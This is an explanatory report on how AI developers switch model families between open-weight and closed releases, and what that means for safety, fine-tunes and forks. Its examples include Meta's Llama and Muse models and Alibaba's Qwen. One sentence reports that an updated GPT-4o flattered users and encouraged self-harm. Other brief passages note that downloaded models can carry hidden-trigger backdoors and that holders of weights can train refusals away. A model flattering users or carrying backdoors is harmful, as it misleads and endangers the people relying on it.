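# Safety effects of switching a model family between open and closed releases

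## What open and closed releases mean for a family of models

A developer can release an AI model in two basic ways. In an open-weight release, it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model. In a closed release, it keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and lets people send requests to the model there. Developers usually release models in families, as successive or parallel versions under one name or as declared successors, and they decide again with each version whether to publish the weights. Some developers, including Meta and Alibaba, have published the weights of one version, withheld those of the next, and later published weights again.

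Meta published the weights of its Llama models up to Llama 4, and thousands of applications, research projects and competing products grew out of the series, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). On 8 April 2026 Meta released a successor, Muse Spark, but did not publish its weights. The public could use the model in the Meta AI app and on its website, and selected partners would get a private preview through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), directed developers to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and to the catalogues of three cloud companies.

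Suppose that a hospital trained Llama 4 further in 2025 to draft medical notes, and runs the result on its own machines. Meta's publication of Llama 4 gave the hospital everything it needed to do this. The closure in April 2026 didn't affect the hospital's existing software, but it left the hospital without a successor that it could download and train in the same way. It got one in October, but couldn't simply swap it in for the old model. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had said that Muse Spark came from a new architecture and new data pipelines, as The Next Web reported. The hospital would have to repeat its training on the new model, test the result, and find machines big enough to run it.

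### Weights and the models people make from them

Weights are a very large file of numbers. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion of them and uses 42 billion at any one step. Anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can run the model without permission. The hardware requirement is substantial, which is why Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separated release from access in *Beyond Release*. They calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, at its original precision of 16 bits per weight requires at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory. That takes eleven of Nvidia's H100 processors, at an upfront cost of $300,000 or more before servers.

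Many people therefore use open-weight models on machines owned by hosting companies. Meta listed seven such services for Muse Spark Open on the day of release, including Together AI and Groq. A hosting company can watch for misuse by logging its customers' requests, and it can limit those requests or block an account. Meta learns of the requests only if the host tells it. If a customer moves the model to their own machines, the host can no longer see the requests either.

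People usually modify published models by training them further. The model they start from is called a base model. Developers use the term for the model produced by the first, long training run, before they teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. People who build on published models use it more loosely, for whichever published version they start from. A fine-tune is the model that results from further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as the hospital's notes.

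Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and takes a lot of memory. For Llama 3.1 405B, Solaiman and colleagues put the requirement at 3.25 terabytes, about four times what the model needs to run. Most people with modest hardware train an adapter instead. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation. If one block of the base model's weights is a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter leaves W unchanged and stores two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is small. The computer then runs the model with W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Because the adapter is a correction to one particular W, it is useless without its base model and can't be applied to a successor with a different architecture.

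A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging fine-tunes of the same base. A compressed copy is smaller than the original but loses some quality. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, pruning deletes some weights, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Meta could advertise Muse Spark Open as a desktop model because of compression. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 1.6 terabytes, but the two Apple computers that Meta recommends have a combined one terabyte of memory, so the copy that runs on them must store its weights at lower precision.

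All of these are derivatives, meaning models made from published weights. A fork is a line of derivatives maintained by people other than the original developer, who issue their own corrections and new versions. Derivatives can also be made from other derivatives. For example, someone may train an adapter for a compressed copy of a stranger's merge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) noted in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many such stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions. Anyone involved along the way can introduce a harmful behaviour, and it becomes hard to say who is accountable for it.

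### Open weights and open source

Journalists and developers often call any downloadable model "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, uses the term more strictly. Open-source software normally comes with a licence that places few restrictions on using or modifying it, and most developers who publish weights do not publish the training code or data. Llama does not meet the stricter standard, because Meta attached restrictive conditions and the only code it released was for running the models. Muse Spark Open's licence has limited commercial terms, so "open-weight" is the accurate word for it too, although PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, recommended it as an open-source choice.

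The difference between open source and open weights matters in practice once a developer closes a model family. If a company abandons an open-source program, volunteers can use the source code to continue roughly where the company stopped. People who have only a model's weights can train the model further, but they cannot repeat the training that produced it, so they cannot build the next version the way the developer would have. They can keep developing a fork for a long time without ever catching up with the developer's later models.

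Closed releases also vary in degree. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through models available only in an app, to models with an API and finally models that customers may fine-tune through the API. Muse Spark began near the restrictive end, and Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. If the hospital had fine-tuned a closed model through an API, the resulting model would be stored on the developer's servers and available only as long as the developer chose to serve it. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that a developer can change the model behind an API without notice, whereas a local copy stays the same until its holder changes it.

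### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot fully reverse an open release because, as Bengio and colleagues wrote, there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a model once the public can download its weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delist a model, which they counted as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. An open release also makes flaws harder to fix. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only offer an update that users may not install.

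In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI responded by restoring the previous version. It could not have replaced the copies people had downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published later that year. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

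Microsoft tried to withdraw a speech model, VibeVoice-TTS, but outsiders kept copies and continued to add to it. Microsoft published the model on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose (Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, 2025). The maintainer of an unofficial package had written on 4 September that Microsoft had deleted the larger version's weights and the code repository earlier that day, and that backups of both were already online (PyPI's *VibeVoice*, 2025). Two days after that post, the maintainer promised unofficial code for fine-tuning the model.

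Copies of the parts of VibeVoice that Microsoft deleted are still available. One Hugging Face user hosts a duplicate of someone else's re-upload. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* offers the whole family under the permissive licence that Microsoft originally granted, with the missing code restored from a community fork. Microsoft still links to the weights of the smaller version, so the withdrawal was never complete. Other people now prepare for deletions in advance. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* redistributes open models as torrents, files that users' computers pass directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. "Forever" is an exaggeration, since a torrent stops working when the last person stops sharing it, but a popular model could remain available for a very long time.

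Closed weights can still be stolen. A theft would have much the same effect as publishing the weights, possibly without any of the safety work that developers do before an open release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Barring theft, closing a version keeps its weights out of circulation but does not recall weights that have already been released.

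### Four kinds of switch

The label "open" or "closed" applies to each version of a model, not to the whole family. Meta's developer site, for example, has listed hosted versions of Muse Spark alongside Llama 3, Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, a Muse model with open weights for agents that run locally. The question of whether Meta is an open or a closed developer therefore has no useful answer. We can, however, describe the switch from one version to another, and there are four kinds of switch.

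A developer may release a closed successor to an open version, as Meta did with Muse Spark after Llama 4. Anyone may still hold the old weights and their derivatives, while only the developer and its partners can run the newer model.

A developer may later publish the weights of a version it first kept closed. Muse Spark Open is an example, though it is not identical to the model Meta had been serving. The Meta engineers writing for PyTorch explained that it builds on the hosted version of August 2026 but had extra safety training to make it more robust against misuse when it runs alone. A hosted model has system-level safeguards outside the weights, such as input filters and usage monitors, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

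In a split family, the developer publishes smaller models while keeping the largest closed, as an ongoing policy. Meta moved towards this in October 2026, when it published Muse Spark Open shortly after launching Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it wants to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A release can belong to two of these categories, since Muse Spark Open is both a late publication and the open half of a split family.

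The last kind of switch is withdrawal, in which the developer takes down weights it has already published. It can stop distributing them, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

In the table, "fixing" means changing the weights that people run. A developer can always publish a corrected file, but each person with a copy decides whether to use it.

| Switch | Who holds the weights | Who can fix them | Who can see their use |
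|---|---|---|---|
| Closed successor to an open version | Old version: anyone who downloaded it. Successor: the developer and any hosting partner | Old version: each holder, for their own copy. Successor: the developer, for all users at once | Old version: whoever runs each copy. Successor: the developer or its partner |
| Later publication of a closed version | The developer alone at first, then anyone who downloads them | The developer, for its own service. Each holder, for a downloaded copy | The developer, on its own service. Hosting companies, for their customers. Nobody else, for private copies |
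| Split family | Smaller models: anyone. Largest model: the developer and any hosting partner | Smaller models: each holder. Largest model: the developer | Smaller models: whoever runs each copy. Largest model: the developer or its partner |
| Withdrawal of published weights | Everyone who already has a copy, and anyone who finds a mirror | Each holder, and the maintainers of forks for people who follow them | Whoever runs each copy |

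Withdrawing a model can leave the developer with less influence over it. People who already have the model would look for a corrected version on the official download page, and the page's download counter is one of the few public signs of how far the model has spread. A developer that deletes the page loses the counter and a way to distribute corrections, while the model remains available on mirrors.

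## Model families that have changed their release status

Meta and Alibaba changed the release status of their leading models during 2026. OpenAI, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's company xAI had done so earlier. The table lists the main versions, with the reason the developer gave for each decision. A dash means launch coverage reported no reason.

| Version | Date | Status | Licence for the weights | Developer's stated reason |
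|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta:** Llama to Llama 4 | February 2023 to April 2025 | Open-weight | Llama licences, with restrictions | Open-source AI is the way forward |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | No weights published | Biological and other risks in early training |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | Spreading control of AI; competing with foreign open models |
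| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Hosted, weights undecided | No weights at launch | – |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed | No weights published | Safety and capability, as a general rule for the strongest models |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open-weight | Muse Model License, limited commercial terms | Freedom to run advanced models anywhere |
| **Alibaba:** Qwen3 | April 2025 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | – |
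| Qwen3-Max-Preview | September 2025 | Closed | No weights published | – |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.7-Max | 2026, before August | Closed, beside smaller open versions | No weights published | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosted 2 August 2026, weights 13 August | Open-weight, text only | Custom, with terms for large businesses | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | – |
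| **OpenAI:** GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Staged, then open-weight | Modified MIT | Fear of misuse |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Closed | No weights published | Revenue, the model's size, control of misuse |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | Wider access to AI made in the United States |
| **Mistral:** Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | Closed | No weights published | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | Giving developers more control |
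| **xAI:** Grok-1 | 17 March 2024 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | – |
| Grok-2.5 | 23 August 2025 | Open-weight | Grok 2 community licence | Older versions open once a successor is established |

### Meta

Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). It sent the first version only to researchers who applied, but copies leaked within about a week. Starting with Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made that decision himself and called open-source AI the way forward, according to *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Downloads passed 600 million after the release of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

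The policy began to shift in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 that April, and *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) described it as widely panned. Meta later admitted that it had raised the model's published test scores by using specialised versions unavailable to the public. In June it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Zuckerberg also started to hint that year that Meta would need to be strict about reducing risks, according to 吕.

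At least four months before the launch, the press had reported that Meta was considering a closed model. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited people familiar with the plans, who said that a model codenamed Avocado, which became Muse Spark, might be closed so that Meta could control it tightly and sell access to it. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, a summary of the same report, said that support for open releases had faded inside the company after Llama 4's poor reception.

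Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that Meta already planned to release a version under an open-source licence. Zuckerberg wrote on the day of the release that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

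In June, Wang gave a safety explanation, telling Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", above all in biology, and that several other risks were elevated. According to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, his position was that Meta could not safely contain these risks in an open release, and that other laboratories were facing the same problem as their models grew.

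This reason differs from the one Bloomberg's sources gave in December, though the two are compatible. Axios reported that Wang's team built the model over the nine months before its launch, so the early training he described could have taken place before those sources spoke. His explanation also fits how Meta justified its hosted releases. According to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta based its decision to release a mode with longer, parallel reasoning in the Meta AI app partly on how reliably the model refused hazardous requests in chemistry and biology. Refusal is learned, and anyone with the weights can train it away, so a model could pass Meta's tests for a hosted release and still be too risky to release with open weights.

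However, a company that wanted to sell access to its model had a good reason to withhold the weights regardless of safety. Kahn's launch report covered Muse Spark's safety tests in some detail but did not mention safety as the reason for withholding them. It is not clear from the public record whether Meta would have published the weights if the biological tests had gone well. A dated account of those tests and of the decision would help by showing which came first.

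Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. Meta distilled Glimmer from the larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification with few conditions. The programmer Simon Willison considered it an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences (*Introducing Muse Glimmer*, 2026). A developer comparing Glimmer with Llama 4 would therefore have to account for the change in licence as well as the change in model.

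Zuckerberg published a long essay on the same day. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported his argument that control of very advanced AI by a few people, companies or governments would lead to worse outcomes for everyone else. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg treated a balance of power as the foundation of safety. This is close to the reverse of Wang's explanation from June, which treated broad access to the weights as a source of danger. Zuckerberg considered concentrated control the larger danger. Nolan also quoted a competitive reason from Zuckerberg, who wanted American open-source models to be the best in the world and asked Washington to remove obstacles to that.

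According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta promised on 10 August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, in the next few weeks. On 2 September it released the more capable Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. On 12 October Meta released two still stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and its *Muse Wonder* (2026) directed developers to the company's API. Meta published the promised weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after the promise, when the model was no longer its most advanced.

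Wang presented this gap as normal practice. He said in October that Meta generally did not open its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability, but that it thought it important to keep opening good models over time and intended to do so, according to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026). "Capability" could mean that stronger models are more dangerous, which would make it part of the safety reason, or that they are worth more to Meta while rivals lack them. Wang did not give a capability level above which Meta would withhold weights, or a delay after which it would release them, so his statement left Meta free to change its practice.

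The October statement also seems to conflict with a September interview in which Zuckerberg said that some laboratories were training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Kitson contrasted this remark with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because Meta did release Muse Wonder, through an API. Zuckerberg also acknowledged in the interview that not everything Meta does is open source. He was defending wide use of AI, which a company can provide without releasing the weights.

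### Alibaba

Alibaba's releases superficially resemble Meta's, going from open to closed and back to open. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Hits 1 Trillion Parameters But Drops Open Source Access* treated the closed release of Qwen3-Max-Preview in September 2025 as a break with the company's tradition. The model had a trillion weights and outperformed Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B on the tests Alibaba published.

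Alibaba had kept its Max models closed since that line began in January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In September, the closed line moved clearly ahead of the open one, but Qwen already included both open and closed models by then. Max users did not lose download access, because Max models had never been downloadable.

The split between Alibaba's open and closed models widened in 2026. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, and published those of the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In September 2025 it had published the weights of Qwen3-Omni, a model for text, images, sound and video, but it withheld those of the later Qwen3.5-Omni, so the Omni models went from open to closed for the people who used them.

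Alibaba's motive is harder to establish than Meta's. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from DeepLearning.AI, noted that Alibaba had begun charging for its Qwen Code programming tool and that the Qwen team's leadership had changed. The article inferred that Alibaba valued revenue from its best models over reach. This inference is plausible, but it is based on timing rather than on anything Alibaba said about the weights.

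In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of a Max model for the first time. It had previewed the model, Qwen3.8-Max, at a conference in Shanghai, days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI made its large open-weight model Kimi K3 available, and it offered Qwen3.8-Max through its API on 2 August. The weights probably followed on 13 August, since 吕 reported their release that same day, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* put it within a week.

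The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max can also do less than the hosted one. API customers could give the hosted model text, images and video, up to a million tokens (pieces of words or other data) at a time. The downloadable version accepts only text and does not support the full million-token length. Alibaba's custom licence for it requires anyone with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. A business that earns more than $50 million a year from hosting it or from coding assistants built on it must seek a separate licence. Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B with its full abilities under the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

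*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* called the publication a strategic shift for Alibaba. One open Max model after more than a year and a half of closed ones is not enough evidence of a lasting policy change.

### OpenAI, Mistral and xAI

OpenAI switched in both directions years before Meta did. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete model on 5 November. In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, to customers through an API and did not publish the weights. It said at the time that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders could run so large a model, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Developers rarely state commercial and safety reasons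 together, which makes GPT-3 one of the better documented closures.

OpenAI released its next open-weight general-purpose language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. In January, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Altman postponed the release twice. The second time, in July, he cited further safety tests and said that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. Competition therefore seems to have prompted the release, while safety work delayed it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying harmful content, but it kept its leading GPT models closed.

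Mistral's flagship line, Mistral Large, went from closed to restricted to fully open, while some of the company's other models stayed closed. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, with open weights in September 2023, then sold Mistral Large as a closed service from February 2024. That July it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence that allowed research but required companies to buy a separate licence for commercial use. In May 2025 it released another closed model, Mistral Medium 3. Mistral Large 3 followed in December 2025 with open weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. By October 2026 the company had released Large 4, a trillion-weight model that Kitson described as a challenge to Chinese dominance among open-weight models.

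xAI's approach is to publish old models after it has replaced them. Musk announced on 11 March 2024 that xAI would open Grok that week, eleven days after he had sued OpenAI and accused it of abandoning its founding commitment to openness. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March, roughly on time. In February 2025 Musk described a general rule, under which xAI would open the last version once the next was fully out, and he expected Grok 3 to be stable enough for this within a few months. The weights of Grok-2.5 arrived on 23 August, about six months later. Their licence was narrower than Grok-1's and barred people from using the model to train other general-purpose models, apart from fine-tunes.

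On the day of that release, Musk said that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months, or around February 2026. In a report of 13 August 2026, 吕 listed Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 as the models xAI had opened, but not Grok 3, so its release appears to have been about six months late by then. 吕 also reported that xAI would not open Grok 4.6 or the forthcoming Grok 4.7 in the short term. People in the industry expected xAI to open Grok 4.6 after releasing several more versions.

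xAI kept its first promise within a week, took about half a year to keep the second and missed the third. The rule is part of the problem because Musk tied a model's release to when its successor was "mature and stable", which xAI alone decides. Someone planning to build on Grok 3 could not have worked out a date from the rule, and the date Musk gave was wrong.

### Safety, revenue and competition

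Developers cited safety as the reason for closing GPT-2 and Muse Spark, and as part of the reason for closing Muse Wonder. OpenAI cited both safety and revenue for GPT-3. When opening models, developers more often cited wide access and national competition, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer and OpenAI did with gpt-oss. No developer here said that it closed a model only to make money. Outside reporters gave that reason for Muse Spark and the closed Qwen models, and revenue probably played some part in both cases. Companies have an interest in describing a profitable closure as a safety measure, which is a reason to ask for evidence of the danger, though the danger may still be real.

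Competition explains the timing of the August 2026 openings better than any new safety finding does. Within a few weeks, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all released prominent open-weight models. 吕 cited a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-model downloads, ahead of American models for the first time. If developers and companies were moving to Chinese models because they could download them, Meta had a strong reason to offer something comparable. Nolan suggested that Meta also wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its earlier models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

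Developers can now release a model's weights without giving up their income from it. According to 吕, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting companies with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot's share can reach 30%. Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max are similar. This weakens the usual assumption that opening a model sacrifices revenue and closing one protects it.

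European law is a less convincing explanation. Kitson linked the release of Muse Spark Open to an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that excuses genuinely open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. But the exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk, and Constantin argued that frontier releases fall into that category. Muse Spark Open's licence also makes it doubtful that the exemption would apply. Glimmer is more likely to benefit because it is smaller and has a permissive licence.

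### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of a switch

Ideally, we would measure how a switch affects safety by comparing open and closed releases of the same model, made at the same time to similar users. None of these families allows that comparison. When Meta moved from Llama 4 to Muse Spark, it replaced the architecture and training data as well as changing the release status. Muse Spark was Meta's first model to reason step by step, and it could use other software and direct several assistant programs at once. According to Kahn, Meta reported matching the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If people misused Muse Spark more or less than Llama 4, any of these changes could be the cause.

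The opening of Muse models in October 2026 presents the same difficulty. If researchers counted twice as many harmful uses of the models in November as in August, some of the increase might come from the published weights. But by then Meta had also released two stronger generations and, in September, launched a personal agent called Muse, which gave the models new tasks and new users. The release status would probably also affect the count, because anyone could study the open models but nobody could monitor their private use.

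The effects of Alibaba's August release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights are hard to separate from the effects of its rivals' actions. On the same day, DeepSeek released the final version of its V4 Pro model and announced that it would raise the peak price for the model's output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a day later. A customer who moved to a self-hosted Qwen model that month might have done so because the weights were available, because DeepSeek had become more expensive, or because the new Qwen model was better.

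The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed between the two releases, so the scores first published for each model aren't comparable. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported a score of 56.6 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max, when the index combined ten tests. When Alibaba released the open Qwen3.8-Max, the index combined nine tests, and the new model scored 58 to Qwen3.7-Max's 47. That is a difference of 11 points, but comparing 58 with the earlier 56.6 would make the open model look barely stronger than its closed predecessor.

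Selection bias is also a problem, because developers do not choose at random which models to publish. If Meta generally keeps its strongest models closed, as Wang said, its open models will be weaker on average and may cause less harm for that reason alone. A study that compared harm from Meta's open and closed models would then make open release look safer than it is. Differences in usage could add to this error, because a closed model with many millions of users may produce more reported incidents than an open one that few people can afford to run.

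The hosted Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Spark Open are among the closest matches, since Meta built one from the other, but they differ in their licence, their users and the extra safety training that Meta gave the open version. GPT-2 offers a different kind of comparison, because OpenAI released the same design in four sizes over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. By November 2019, it had reported no strong evidence of misuse. But each release increased capability as well as openness. Two researchers also published a replica of the full-size model that August, so anyone could download a similar model more than two months before OpenAI released the full-size weights.

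## What happens to fine-tunes and forks when the next version is closed

The hospital that fine-tuned Llama 4 to draft medical notes still had a working model on the day Meta released Muse Spark. If it had trained an adapter instead of adjusting all the weights, its tool would depend on both the adapter and the exact version of Llama 4 the adapter was trained on, so the hospital would need its own copy of each. If it downloaded the base model from a public site each time it set up a machine, it would be relying on someone else to keep hosting a model that Meta had moved on from.

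The adapter could not move to Muse Spark, because an adapter is a correction to the weights of a particular base model. If a matrix in the old model has 5,120 rows and columns and its counterpart in the new model has 6,144, the computer cannot add the correction. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta described Muse Spark as an architectural redesign, in which case the old matrix may have no counterpart at all. Even where the sizes match, an old adapter is likely to keep some of its effect only if the developer made the new version by training the old weights a little further.

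The hospital could not train a new adapter on Muse Spark either, because Meta's app and website don't offer fine-tuning. It could still carry over the notes it had trained on, its doctors' corrections and the test cases it used to check the result.

### Four choices after a closure

The hospital could keep the old model, and its tests would stay valid because the weights don't change. But nobody upstream would be looking for flaws or preparing a better version, while anyone could keep studying the weights for new ways around the model's refusals. The risk is modest for a tool that only doctors use, and higher for a chatbot that answers patients. Even before Llama's closure, at the start of 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* noted that Meta was neither updating nor supporting the family. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 24% of the 1,411 developers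 surveyed named ongoing maintenance and updates as a challenge, which gives some idea of the burden.

The hospital could instead train an open model from another family on the same notes. If it had wanted the strongest one, it would probably have chosen a Chinese model. Lambert (2026) wrote in October, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The safety drawback of switching is that all testing starts again on an unfamiliar base. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) warned in *Project Greenhouse* that a downloaded model can contain political biases or backdoors (behaviours set off by a hidden trigger), even if it runs on an isolated machine. Retraining may correct every fault that the new owner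 tests for and still leave others. That objection also applies to Llama, since Meta did not publish its training data. The hospital would exchange one partly unknown base for another, and could no longer rely on its experience of how the first one fails.

Moving to the hosted successor would leave much of the safety work to the developer, which can correct a flaw for every user and watch for misuse. But patient notes would then leave the hospital's machines, and the hospital would depend on the provider to keep the service online. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after a US government directive restricted access by foreign nationals. The government later lifted the controls. Lin and colleagues cited this as an example of how an organisation can lose a capability through decisions outside its control. They also noted that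 Fable 5 at launch passed requests flagged by its safeguards, including some about biology, to a less capable model. A hospital that writes about infections would need to check how often this happened to its own requests and how it affected the quality of the notes.

Finally, the hospital could continue training Llama 4 on its own, or join others who maintain a fork. Lin and colleagues argued that this can end in "the model equivalent of a 'dead end'" once the developer stops publishing suitable versions. With the weights alone, the maintainers can't redo the first long training run with a different mix of data, a different objective or another architecture. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless, so the maintainers have to repeat their safety tests after each round.

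The dead-end argument is convincing about the fork, but less so about the hospital. A hospital with ten thousand corrected notes can quickly train another base on them. A company that has spent two years and most of its budget continuing to train one base has much more to lose. The hospital also could not adopt the remedy that Lin and colleagues propose. They trained a model from scratch on public data with a handful of graphics processors, but it only ranks search results by relevance, and they did not expect to compete with large companies on general reasoning.

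Organisations can combine these choices. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models. The hospital could keep its notes tool on Llama 4 for a year, use a hosted model for work that involves no patient data, and test other open bases in the meantime.

Meta's return to open releases let the hospital choose between Muse Glimmer and the much larger Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert's summary, the larger model's licence requires a company to obtain separate terms if its whole business takes in more than $20 million a month. Many large hospitals exceed that amount. The licence permits internal applications, so the hospital may be allowed to draft notes for its own doctors, but it would need a lawyer's opinion before selling the tool to other hospitals.

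### What people build on published weights

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from, to draw family trees. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Thirteen of Granite's eighteen direct descendants were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes, only two of which had descendants of their own. Closing the next version therefore affects many people who never downloaded anything from the original developer and may not know whose weights they depend on.

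Records also get worse from parent model to child. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and risks, tend to become shorter and more automated. About a third of models had no card. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the upstream model's terms. After a closure, someone who inherits a third-generation derivative may have to work out which base model it came from and what that model's original licence allowed.

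A good fork could in principle replace the closed family as the common base for new models. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, measured how often something like this happens. They retrieved records of 2.56 million models in February 2026 and built a network that included 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantised copies and 14,455 merges. For each derivative that had descendants of its own, they counted the new models published in the next 90 days that were built on the derivative alone (X), on its parent alone (Z) or on both (Y), and calculated (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z). The index is 1 if all the new models are built on the derivative alone and −1 if all are built on the parent alone. With three models built on the derivative, two on the parent and one on both, it is about 0.17.

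The index averaged −0.53 over 29,286 derivatives, and its most common value was close to −1. Most people go back to the original base even when a derivative is available, so a fork starts at a disadvantage in becoming the common replacement. However, a 90-day window mostly captures behavior while the parent is still fairly new. People might behave differently once the parent is two years old and its developer no longer supports it, and nobody has yet calculated the index for that situation.

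### Whether adoption changed when a family closed

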